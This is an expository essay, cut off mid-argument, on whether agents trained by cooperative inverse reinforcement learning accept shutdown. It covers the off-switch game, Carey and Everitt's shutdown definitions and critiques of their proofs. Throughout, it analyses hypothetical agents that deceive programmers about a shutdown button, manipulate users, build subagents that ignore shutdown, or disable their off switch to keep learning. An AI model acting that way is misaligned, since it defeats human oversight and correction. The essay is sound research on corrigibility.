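# When agents trained by cooperative inverse reinforcement learning shut down as they should, and why the conditions rarely hold

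## The shutdown problem and the assistance game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), later called the assistance game, is a design for artificial agents in which a machine works for a person without knowing in advance what that person wants. The machine has no goal other than the person's, which it learns from what the person does. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed the design in 2016. Part of its appeal is that the machine might let people switch it off. A machine with a goal of its own usually has a reason to keep running when people want it to stop. Because a CIRL machine serves the person's goal and is unsure what that goal is, it could instead treat a request to stop as evidence about the goal, and stop.

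Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, proved that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. They added that these conditions hold only in restricted circumstances. In their theorem, which combines a model of shutdown with a model of assistance, "when it should" has an exact meaning that differs from "when someone tells it to".

### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to resist

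The usual argument that an agent will resist shutdown assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is given that action. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) pointed out that for almost any utility function U, an agent will get more U if it is still there to pursue U tomorrow. Switching the agent off or rewriting its goal would therefore reduce U, which gives it a reason to resist both even if it has no instinct for self-preservation.

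It also makes no difference if the agent finds out that its programmers made a mistake. Suppose they meant to install a goal U* but installed U. The agent may understand this, but it still rates every option by U, including letting the programmers install U*, and that option scores badly by U. Deceiving the programmers about its goal may score quite well.

Soares and colleagues considered rewarding the agent for shutting down as a fix for this problem. In their three-step model, the agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility comes from the programmers' first attempt at a utility function. If somebody does, the agent gets a set reward for shutting down. This can still give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent's normal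 course of action is worth 10 if the button stays unpressed and carries a 50% chance of a press, while some deception lowers that value to 9 and the chance of a press to 10%. With a shutdown reward of 0, honesty has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and deception 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Deception remains the better choice for any reward below 7.75. A very large reward creates the opposite incentive. If another trick also lowers the value to 9 but raises the chance of a press to 90%, it becomes the better choice once the reward exceeds 10.25. An agent that cannot reach the button might do harm on purpose to get the programmers to press it.

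The agent in this example behaves as it should between those limits, which suggests tuning the reward so that a press always leaves the agent with what it would have expected to earn without one. Researchers call this utility indifference, and Soares and colleagues found two problems with it. An agent with this reward plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't give up even a tiny amount of utility to ensure that the machines it programs also respond to the button. It also has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. Building an arm that presses the button on tails has an expected utility of 10, because the compensation for a press equals the agent's average utility when the button isn't pressed, and the button now goes unpressed only on heads.

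Soares and colleagues used the term *corrigible* for an agent that tolerates or assists outside correction. At a minimum, such an agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it tends to repair it, or at least to report the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents. These criteria are informal, but for the button they also wrote down five requirements on a utility function: the agent must shut down when the button is pressed, have no incentive to prevent a press, have no incentive to cause one, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal task. No utility function in their paper meets all five. Nayebi (2026) still uses the five as the definition of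 corrigibility.

They also considered making the agent uncertain about its own utility function, but thought this insufficient. Such an agent can change its mind about what to do, but it will resist when programmers try to correct the rule it uses to decide. In their deliberately crude example, the programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whatever that turns out to involve, and count on voicing their dissatisfaction if things go badly. The agent tries to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists when they try to turn it off. CIRL also makes the agent uncertain about its goal, but the goal is a particular person's actual payoff, and the agent treats that person's conduct as evidence about it. Whether the objection applies to CIRL therefore depends on whether the agent reads that evidence correctly.

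### A game with one payoff

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a simple example set in a kitchen. A human wants to make a certain recipe, but the robot working with her does not know which one. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make it together.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced games of this kind to fix two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and works out which reward function would make that behaviour optimal. First, a robot that watches a person in the morning and adopts the reward function it infers will try to get coffee for itself. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible, as though no robot were there, teaches the robot less than she would by explaining the steps and showing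 it where the spare coffee is. The paper therefore makes the human and the robot players in one game and gives both the human's payoff.

A CIRL game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions. It also has a set Θ of reward parameters and a reward function $r(s, a_h, a_r; \theta)$, which depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and θ. A joint distribution $P_0$ covers the starting state and θ, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to later rewards. The game begins with a state and a θ drawn from $P_0$. Only the human sees θ, but both players know $P_0$. At every step, both see the state, act, receive the same reward and see each other's action.

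The robot's *prior* is the probability it gives to each possible θ before seeing the human act. Its *posterior* is the probability it gives to each θ after taking her behaviour into account. To get the posterior by Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the probability that a human with that θ would have acted as she did, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To do this, it needs a model of how a human with a given θ acts.

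Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Under a uniform prior the average θ is 1/2, so a robot that hadn't seen the human's choice would expect a value of 50 from the mixed batch and 45 from either of the others, and would make the mixed batch. But suppose the robot knows that the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is above 2/3. If the robot sees her make two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. It then expects 90 × 5/6 = 75 from staples, 50 from the mixed batch and 15 from paperclips, so it makes staples.

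The shared payoff also gives the human a reason to teach. When θ = 0.49, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1, if she ignored the robot. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each leads it to make the mixed batch, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate aim.

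Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play its half of an optimal joint plan by tracking only the current state and its current belief about θ. That plan assumes that the human and robot can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. The researchers concede that nobody can program a person to follow her half, so a working robot has to cope with whatever the person does.

### Shutdown as a chain of five variables

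Carey and Everitt, working at Oxford and DeepMind, treated the human in just this way. In their model she is no longer a player. Her behaviour is a fixed part of the world, and only the agent makes decisions. A *shutdown problem*, in their definition, contains a causal path through five variables, D1 → H → D2 → S → U:

- D1 is the agent's first decision.
- H is the human's request, and H = 0 is a request to shut down.
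- D2 is the agent's second decision, which comes after the request.
- S is the shutdown event itself, and S = 0 means that the agent and any subagents have shut down.
- U is the human's utility, on a scale where 0 is the neutral level.

Zero means "stop" for both H and S. Other variables can lie on the path or beside it. The most important is L, the human's latent values, which the agent cannot observe directly and which correspond to θ in the CIRL game.

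In the model behind the diagram, a function determines the value of each non-decision variable from its causes and some random noise, and a policy, written π, determines the decisions. One can then compute what normally happens under a policy, and what would happen if somebody intervened to set a variable to a particular value. Such an intervention is written do(), so do(H = 0) means "make the request a shutdown request, whatever the human would have asked for".

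Carey and Everitt use separate variables for the decision D2 and the event S because the two can differ in practice. A single variable would make every decision to stop succeed by definition. But an agent may have used D1 to build subagents that do not take orders. Soares and colleagues described an agent that writes the control software for a site full of heavy machinery. If that software does not respond to the shutdown signal, the agent can decide to stop and halt its own program while the machinery keeps running. D2 is then a decision to stop, but S does not equal 0. Conversely, if a person unplugs a robot, S = 0 regardless of D2.

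They also allowed the human to behave in any way, whereas the off-switch game, an earlier and smaller CIRL model, assumes a human who chooses rationally or nearly so. Although a shutdown problem has only one request, it can serve as a snapshot of any moment in a longer interaction. D2 is then the agent's decision at that moment, and D1 is everything it decided earlier.

### The chat-bot and its two policies

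The running example in *Human Control* is a highly capable future chatbot that is rewarded in training for the time a person spends talking to it. Some people value the conversation and others don't. The bot can steer the conversation to influence whether the user asks it to stop, and if she does ask, it can open a new chat window and carry on.

Carey and Everitt reduced this to a few functions. The user's latent value $l$ is 1 if she values the conversation and 0 if she does not, each with probability 1/2. The bot's first decision $m$ is 1 if it manipulates her and 0 if it does not. Her request is $h = m \oplus l$, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Without manipulation, $h = l$, so she asks the bot to stop ($h = 0$) exactly when she does not value the conversation. Manipulation flips her request. The bot's second decision $o$ is 1 if it goes on and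 0 if it stops, and it alone determines the outcome, $s = o$. Her utility is $u = s(2l - 1)$, which is 0 if the bot stops, 1 if it goes on and she values the conversation, and −1 if it goes on and she does not.

*Respect and obey* is the policy of doing as she asks without manipulating her ($m = 0$, $o = h$). *Manipulate and invert* is the policy of manipulating her and then doing the opposite of what she asks ($m = 1$, $o = 1 - h$).

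| Policy | Her values $l$ | Her request $h$ | Outcome $s$ | Her utility $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | 1 (likes it) | 1 (go on) | 1 (goes on) | 1 |
| Respect and obey | 0 (dislikes it) | 0 (stop) | 0 (stops) | 0 |
| Manipulate and invert | 1 (likes it) | 0 (stop) | 1 (goes on) | 1 |
| Manipulate and invert | 0 (dislikes it) | 1 (go on) | 0 (stops) | 0 |

Carey and Everitt give the expected utility of the policy "respect and obey" as 1/2. Their functions yield the same figure for "manipulate and invert". No policy can do better, because under both of these the bot runs exactly when the user benefits. Yet the manipulating bot does the opposite of what she says, whether she tells it to stay or to go. Anyone who thinks something is wrong with that bot needs a standard other than the user's expected utility.

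### What it means to shut down properly

Carey and Everitt's definitions supply several such standards. An agent is *obedient* if it is certain to shut down whenever the human requests it, including in cases where she would not normally have done so:

$$P^{\pi}(S = 0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)) = 1$$

Obedience does little good if the human gives the wrong instruction, so there is a condition on her as well. She is *vigilant* if she requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, stopping would be better for her than letting the agent's policy run. In symbols $pa^H$ stands for what she can observe, and $U_{S=0}$ for the utility she would get if the agent were to shut down:

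$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \implies H = 0$$

She may ask more often than necessary and still count as vigilant. A variable C is 0 when she is vigilant and 1 when she is not, and a policy *ensures vigilance* if $P^{\pi}(C = 0) = 1$.

That leaves a loophole. Suppose an agent has arranged matters so that going on gives the human −1 and stopping gives her −5. A vigilant human does not ask it to stop, an obedient agent has nothing to obey, and she is worse off than if she had never met it. To close the loophole Carey and Everitt call an agent *cautious* if shutting it down would leave her expected utility at the neutral level or above:

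$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$$

A policy that is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious is *shutdown instructable*. It is *weakly* shutdown instructable if it ensures vigilance, is cautious and obeys every request that actually occurs, $P^{\pi}(S \neq 0, H = 0) = 0$. If every user liked the chat-bot, nobody would ask it to stop, even without manipulation. A bot with no working stop function would then be weakly instructable but not fully instructable, since it would keep talking under do(H = 0).

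Instructability requires someone to watch the agent all the time, and often nobody can. So Carey and Everitt also defined a property that does not depend on the request. A policy is *shutdown aligned* if it is certain to shut down whenever, given what the human can observe, stopping would be better for her than the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \implies P^{\pi}(S = 0 \mid pa^H) = 1$$

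This must hold for every $pa^H$ with positive probability. Like a vigilant human, an aligned agent may err on the side of stopping too often. The condition on the left is the same as in the definition of vigilance, but here it must lead to a shutdown by the agent rather than a request by the human.

The next table applies all of this to the chat-bot. Two more policies from the same functions help show what each property excludes. Under one, the bot manipulates the user and then obeys her. Under the other, it doesn't manipulate her but never stops, which is roughly what training it to maximize talking time would produce.

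| Policy | Expected utility | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Cautious | Shutdown instructable | Shutdown aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | 1/2 | yes | yes | yes | yes, fully | yes |
| Manipulate and invert | 1/2 | no | yes | yes | no, not even weakly | yes |
| Manipulate and obey | −1/2 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Never stop | 0 | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Every policy is cautious, because stopping always gives exactly 0 in this example. The "yes" for vigilance under manipulate and invert is surprising, because the manipulation reverses the user's request. She still counts as vigilant because the definition compares stopping with the policy the agent will actually follow, and this bot stops anyway whenever she dislikes the conversation, so she never needs to ask. The policy fails only on obedience, because half the time she asks the bot to stop and it carries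 on. Manipulation does destroy vigilance when the bot then obeys, because a user who dislikes the conversation asks for more of it and gets it.

A shutdown aligned policy is one that never does worse for the human than stopping would, in any situation she can distinguish. The formula reduces to this because a policy that is certain to stop in some situation does exactly as well there as stopping, so stopping cannot be strictly better.

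Carey and Everitt call a policy *beneficial* if the human's expected utility under it is at least neutral, $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq 0$. Their first results show that a policy is beneficial if it is aligned and cautious, or if it is shutdown instructable. An aligned policy does at least as well as stopping in every situation, so it does at least as well on average, $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]$. If the policy is also cautious, the right-hand side is at least 0, so the policy is beneficial. Every shutdown instructable policy meets both conditions. It is aligned because a vigilant human asks the agent to stop wherever stopping is better, and an obedient agent then stops. It is cautious by definition. The guarantee is modest, because the bot that never stops is also beneficial, with an expected utility of exactly 0, even though half of its users would prefer it to stop.

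Carey and Everitt regard instructability as a variant of what Soares and colleagues meant by corrigibility, and compare it with the informal criteria one at a time. Obedience covers assistance with shutdown. Because S includes subagents and the request has to reach S, obedience also covers maintaining the shutdown mechanism and building only agents that will stop. Instructability only partly rules out manipulation. A cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot escape shutdown by threats or deception, but it may still manipulate people about other things if it does enough good at the same time. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. Soares and colleagues also ruled out *attempts* to deceive, which depend on intention, whereas instructability concerns only behaviour and its consequences. This makes instructability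 easier to test, but also makes it a property of the agent and a particular human together, so the same agent might be instructable with an attentive user and not with a distracted one.

Given a shutdown problem in which L stands for what the human wants, the CIRL agent adopts a policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$. In the chat-bot example the maximum is 1/2, which the agent can reach only by running when the user likes the conversation and stopping when she does not. It is therefore certain to be shutdown aligned. But "respect and obey" and "manipulate and invert" both reach this maximum, and the CIRL objective does not favour the policy that does as she asks.

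## The argument that uncertainty makes a machine accept shutdown

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that, under certain assumptions, a CIRL robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The paper, written by CIRL's designers several years before Carey and Everitt's theorem, reduces the assistance game to a single decision, which makes the argument easy to check.

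Stuart Russell, one of the four designers, has since made this argument part of a wider case about how to build AI. He uses the term "standard model" for the usual approach, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that this approach fails outside the laboratory because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. For example, an algorithm that picks social media posts to maximise clicks can get more of them by manipulating its users into clicking more predictably. His alternative rests on three principles that match the design of CIRL: the machine serves only human preferences, starts out uncertain about them and learns them from human behaviour.

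### Act, switch off or wait

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action a, which is worth $U_a$ to the human. She knows $U_a$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose a and wait, in which case she either switches it off or lets it do a. The table shows her payoffs, which the robot shares.

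| Robot's choice | She presses the switch | She does not press it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | $U_a$ |
| Act | $U_a$ | $U_a$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Her decision matters only if the robot waits. Let $\pi^H(U_a)$ be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth $U_a$ to her. The robot's incentive to wait is then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\}$$

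The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. The robot waits if Δ is positive and takes that alternative if Δ is negative.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and probability 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human lets the action go ahead exactly when it is good for her, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. So Δ is 6 − 2 = 4, and the robot waits.

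### Why waiting is never worse with a rational human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the human rational if she allows the action whenever $U_a$ is at least 0 and presses the switch whenever it is below 0. Their Theorem 1 shows that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, and that if the robot also gives some probability to both $U_a > 0$ and $U_a < 0$, Δ is strictly positive and waiting is the only optimal choice.

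The proof splits the robot's expectation into possible gains and possible losses:

$$G = \mathbb{E}[U_a \mid U_a > 0]\,\Pr(U_a > 0), \qquad B = \mathbb{E}[-U_a \mid U_a < 0]\,\Pr(U_a < 0)$$

Acting brings both the gain G and the loss B, so it is worth G − B. Switching off brings neither, so it is worth 0. Waiting is worth G, because the human allows the action in the good cases and stops it in the bad ones. Waiting therefore beats acting by B and beats switching off by G, and Δ is the smaller of these two margins. In the example, G is 6 and B is 4, so Δ is 4.

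Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe how the robot reasons about a human, H, and a proposed action, a: "If H doesn't switch me off, then a must be good for H." If H does switch it off, the action must have been bad for her, and the robot should prefer not to have taken it.

They compare this to a standard result about the value of information. Someone who sees free evidence before choosing can still make the choice she would have made without it, so on average she does at least as well. In the off-switch game, the evidence is the human's decision, which reveals whether $U_a$ is above or below zero. The robot doesn't choose again, but a rational human makes the choice the robot would have made if it had known the sign of $U_a$. In the example, learning that sign first would raise the robot's expected payoff from 2 to 6, a gain of 4, which equals Δ.

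Uncertainty about the objective usually doesn't matter, but it does here because the robot can learn more by waiting. If it could learn nothing more, it could treat the action as worth its average value, which is 2 in the example, and act. Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this shortcut is invalid when more evidence about the objective can arrive. A robot that used the average anyway would have no reason to wait for that evidence.

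The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The next table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −10 and varies the probability the robot assigns to +10.

| Probability of +10 | Acting | Switching off | Waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when the robot's belief follows a bell curve. Δ rises with the spread of the curve and falls as its mean moves away from zero. Theorem 1 still applies to the robot that is 99% sure, but that robot prefers waiting by only 0.1. The game has no penalty for waiting, and if asking the human lowered the payoff by 0.2, this robot would act without asking.

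In Carey and Everitt's terms, a robot that waits for a rational human is shutdown instructable because it is obedient and cautious and the human is vigilant. In the chat-bot example, the policy "manipulate and invert" was also optimal. The off-switch game excludes that policy partly because the robot cannot manipulate the human.

### Certain robots and random switches

A robot that is certain of $U_a$ has nothing to learn from the human, and any chance that she errs counts against waiting. Waiting is therefore optimal only if the human is rational (Corollary 1). When the robot knows that the action is good, Δ is $-U_a(1 - \pi^H(U_a))$, the payoff it expects to lose because she might stop the action by mistake. When it knows that the action is bad, Δ is $U_a\,\pi^H(U_a)$, the harm it expects because she might let the action through. Neither value can be above zero. If the robot knows that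 the action is worth 10 and she would wrongly press the switch one time in twenty, waiting is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10. Even if she never errs, Δ is zero and the robot has no reason to prefer waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that traditional agents are in this position because they take their reward function for granted.

The incentive also disappears if the robot models the human as random noise, shutting it down with a fixed probability whatever the action is worth. If p is the chance that she lets the action go ahead, waiting is worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U_a]$. This is a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. In the original example, a rational human lets the action go ahead 60% of the time, only when it is better than switching off, and waiting is worth 6. If a random device also lets it go ahead 60% of the time,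 waiting is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot prefers to act, which is worth 2.

The argument requires the human's decision to depend on $U_a$, whether or not she is modeled as a player. In Carey and Everitt's model, the human is also part of the environment, but her request can still depend on her latent values.

### How much the designers claim

The result avoids several of the problems that Soares and colleagues found with rewarding shutdown. Nobody has to tune a reward so that the robot neither avoids the switch nor seeks it. A robot that is unsure whether its action is good prefers waiting to switching itself off, so it doesn't bring about its own shutdown for no reason.

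Russell has sometimes stated the conclusion very strongly. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes him as writing that "no matter how intelligent they become, machines will always defer to humans". He is more careful in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he writes that an uncertain robot has a "non-negative incentive" to allow itself to be switched off. Conference slides by Russell (2017) state the premise that separates the two claims, which is that the human will switch the robot off only if that leads to better outcomes by her true objective. Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect deference from a robot that doubts that premise.

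The designers also didn't recommend making a robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that has many possible actions and knows nothing about the human will propose the wrong ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the effect in a version of the game where the robot first gets a noisy signal of the human's preference. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. Nalisnick adds in the lecture slides *The Off-Switch Problem* that a robot whose prior always leaves some chance of harm will keep stopping to ask, so people lose the benefits of automation.

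The argument assumes a robot that already tries to maximise the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such an agent is a difficult open problem, and Theorem 1 doesn't help with it. An agent might also accept shutdown for reasons other than uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions a proposal by Thornley for agents that have no preference between longer and shorter runs, which wouldn't need to be uncertain about their objective.

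### Agents that may not value learning

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, grants that AI agents follow some decision rule, but questions whether it would be the rule that the designers assume. His starting point is a theorem about the value of information that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose that an agent with probabilities p will learn which one of several exclusive possibilities E is true, and then choose an action f. Good's theorem states that

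$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}_{p(\cdot \mid E)}(f) \;\geq\; \max_f \mathbb{E}_p(f)$$

The left side is the expected value of learning before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that learning is free and changes neither its options nor its utilities, and that the agent is certain to *conditionalize*, which means replacing p with its probabilities given E.

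Neth first challenges the assumption that the agent maximizes expected utility. Under a rival theory, risk-weighted expected utility, an agent gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. It may refuse free evidence because the evidence could mislead it into one of those outcomes. An agent that lacks precise probabilities may also refuse. A referee for Neth's paper replied that people could choose not to build such agents. Neth concedes that this is reasonable, but many people are themselves sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want their machines to be as well.

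Neth also doubts that an agent could be certain that it will conditionalize. Conditionalizing is computationally intractable in general, even approximately. An advanced agent would probably also know that it is a physical system whose updating can go wrong. Neth argues that for any probability of such a failure, however small, there is some situation in which maximising expected utility means turning down free information.

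These objections damage Good's theorem more than they damage Theorem 1. In the off-switch game with a rational human, waiting yields the larger of $U_a$ and 0, whatever $U_a$ is. An agent needs neither precise probabilities nor expected utility to prefer an option that is never worse and sometimes better. It doesn't need to update correctly either, because the human's decision takes effect directly. The objections start to matter if her decision can be misleading, or if the robot hears her answer and then chooses again. Neth notes that the source of the problem depends on which version of the game is meant. The version in which the robot chooses again may well be the realistic one, since Nalisnick lists among the game's limitations that it may be hard to make an agent carry out the decision it showed the human.

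### Signals that may mislead

In his other argument, Neth keeps all of Good's assumptions but drops the assumption that the human's decision reveals what she wants. He adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In Russell's version, Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. The expected value is 10 if Rob books at once and 0.6 × 30 = 18 if he asks her first.

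Neth changes the range to between −10 and 90, so that Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Then he supposes that Alice's answer is the wrong way round with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Asking becomes worth

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 + 0.1\,\varepsilon \times (-5) = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, and Rob then books without asking. With Russell's original numbers, Rob would keep asking until ε reached about 31%. The more confident Rob is, the smaller the error rate needed to stop it from deferring, and any error rate above zero is enough if Rob starts out sufficiently confident.

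The example also shows the difference between learning Alice's answer and deferring to it. If ε is 2%, booking still has an expected value of about 2.8 after Alice says no, so Rob would book anyway. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is therefore worth 40, the same as booking at once. Deferring is worth slightly less, so Rob has a reason to avoid being bound by her answer, though not to avoid hearing it.

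Neth considers several replies. Designers might program Rob to ignore the possibility of misleading answers, but Rob would then misunderstand human psychology and do badly at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. One might also say that Rob is right not to defer if Alice's answers are unreliable. Neth agrees, provided Rob's prior is reasonable. But uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from having to specify a reward function correctly, and he presumes that specifying the right prior is just as hard. Another reply is that failures of deference would be rare. Neth answers that one irreversible action could be catastrophic, and he sees no good reason to expect failures to be rare when people so often mislead others, and themselves, about what they want.

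The reply that Rob is right not to defer seems to match the designers' own view. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated human error as a reason for less deference, and warned that a robot overconfident about utility will be difficult to correct. Neth's argument is therefore hard to use against their paper as a whole, but it undercuts the claim that machines will *always* defer. Theorem 1 holds for every prior if the human is rational, but the result depends on the prior once there is a misleading signal, however rare.

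Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, answer one part of Neth's worry. They changed the off-switch game so that the robot first learns from the human's reported preferences, and found that in variants of this game she has no incentive to lie. This removes strategic lying as a source of misleading signals, but not self-deception or a bad microphone. They also found that a rational human always keeps the robot under her supervision. If she is rational only within the limits of her abilities ("boundedly rational"), the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility.

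Benavoli and colleagues also identify a problem that Neth doesn't discuss. People who train language models often ask a person which of two answers she prefers, and don't let her say that she can't compare them. If she can't, she may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues show that the robot will then wrongly treat her changing choices as mistakes, which weakens its reason to defer to her. They propose dropping the assumption that her preferences are complete, so that she can answer "neither".

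### What the game leaves out

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant to whether the robot's action is good for her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that if the human and the robot each know things the other doesn't, the robot may not defer even when the human is perfectly rational.

The game also assumes that the robot's initial belief matches the distribution from which $U_a$ is drawn. A robot that wrongly assigns zero probability to $U_a < 0$ sees no benefit in waiting, even if the human badly wants to stop it.

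The game also ends after one decision. Rohin Shah, in a summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, observes that in practice a robot that escapes shutdown can go on learning. If it is fairly confident that some action is safe, such as doing nothing, it may do better to disable the switch, take that action and watch the human until it understands why she wanted to stop it than to accept a payoff of zero for the rest of time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves acknowledged that a robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn, and then decide if it can learn about the objective from anything other than the human's use of the switch. Shah doesn't think this is obviously bad, since the robot stays idle until it can be useful. He expects really bad outcomes only if it becomes confident in the wrong reward.

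## The four conditions for shutdown alignment

In the off-switch game, the robot can't influence the human before she decides, and it stops when she presses the switch. Carey and Everitt's Proposition 18 covers shutdown problems in general, where neither is guaranteed. It lists four conditions under which a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned, meaning it is certain to shut down whenever what the human can observe favours stopping.

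One step of the proof in the paper's appendix is invalid. A different argument proves the result, but it requires a stronger version of one condition and makes another unnecessary. It also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the agent's model of the world and of the human is correct.

### The proposition

Let π be the policy that the CIRL agent adopts, $pa^{D_2}$ what the agent observes when it makes its second decision, and $U_{D_2=0}$ the utility the human would get if that decision were to stop. The policy is shutdown aligned if:

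1. The agent knows the human's latent values from its observations: $P^{\pi}(l \mid pa^{D_2}) = 1$.
2. The agent controls shutdown: $P^{\pi}(S = D_2) = 1$.
3. The human does not request shutdown when it is not needed: $P^{\pi}(H = 0 \mid U > U_{D_2=0}) = 0$.
4. The agent knows what the human observes: $Pa^H \subseteq Pa^{D_2} \cup \{L\}$.

Condition 4 requires the agent to observe everything the human can observe except L, which condition 1 already covers.

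The chat-bot meets all four conditions under the policy "respect and obey". It remembers that it has not manipulated the user, so it can infer from her request whether she likes the conversation. It alone decides whether the conversation continues. A user who likes the conversation doesn't ask it to stop. Finally, her request depends only on her values and on whether the bot manipulated her, and the bot knows both.

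Condition 3 rules out needless shutdown requests but does not require the human to make necessary ones, so a human who never asks for a shutdown meets it. Vigilance is the opposite requirement, since a vigilant human always asks when she should but may also ask when she need not. None of the four conditions requires her to be vigilant. Carey and Everitt did have to assume that the agent leaves the human vigilant when they analysed utility indifference and a later version of it, which makes the agent prepare for a shutdown request without trying to influence it. If Proposition 18 is right, CIRL does not need that assumption.

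### The gap in the proof

The proof of Proposition 18 compares the actual human with a hypothetical one, whose request is written $H_{g^H}$. Elsewhere in the paper, $g^H$ stands for a change in how the human makes requests. The proof doesn't define this change, but it refers to "a vigilant human", and the proof of another theorem in the same appendix treats $H_{g^H} = 0$ as interchangeable with the situation in which a vigilant human has to request shutdown. The hypothetical human is therefore most naturally read as a person who sees what the actual human sees and requests shutdown exactly when stopping would be better for her in expectation.

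Carey and Everitt set out to show that the agent never goes on when this vigilant human would have asked it to stop:

$$P(S = 1, H_{g^H} = 0, pa^{D_2}) = 0$$

On the natural reading, this is what shutdown alignment requires. By conditions 1 and 4, the agent knows everything on which the vigilant human would base her request, so it can work out whether she would ask. If she wouldn't, there is nothing to prove. If she would, the proof has to show that stopping is the agent's best decision, which it tries to do with Bayes' rule:

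$$P(\text{better to go on} \mid \text{she would ask}) \propto P(\text{better to go on})\, P(\text{she would ask} \mid \text{better to go on}) = 0$$

Here "she" is the vigilant human, and it is better to go on when $U > U_{D_2=0}$. The idea is that she would never ask for a shutdown when going on is better, which requires the last factor to be zero. Condition 3 gives a zero for the *actual* human's request $H$, but the proof needs one for the vigilant human's request. To bridge this gap, it uses "the fact that" $H = 0 \implies H_{g^H} = 0$, meaning that whenever the actual human asks, the vigilant one would ask too.

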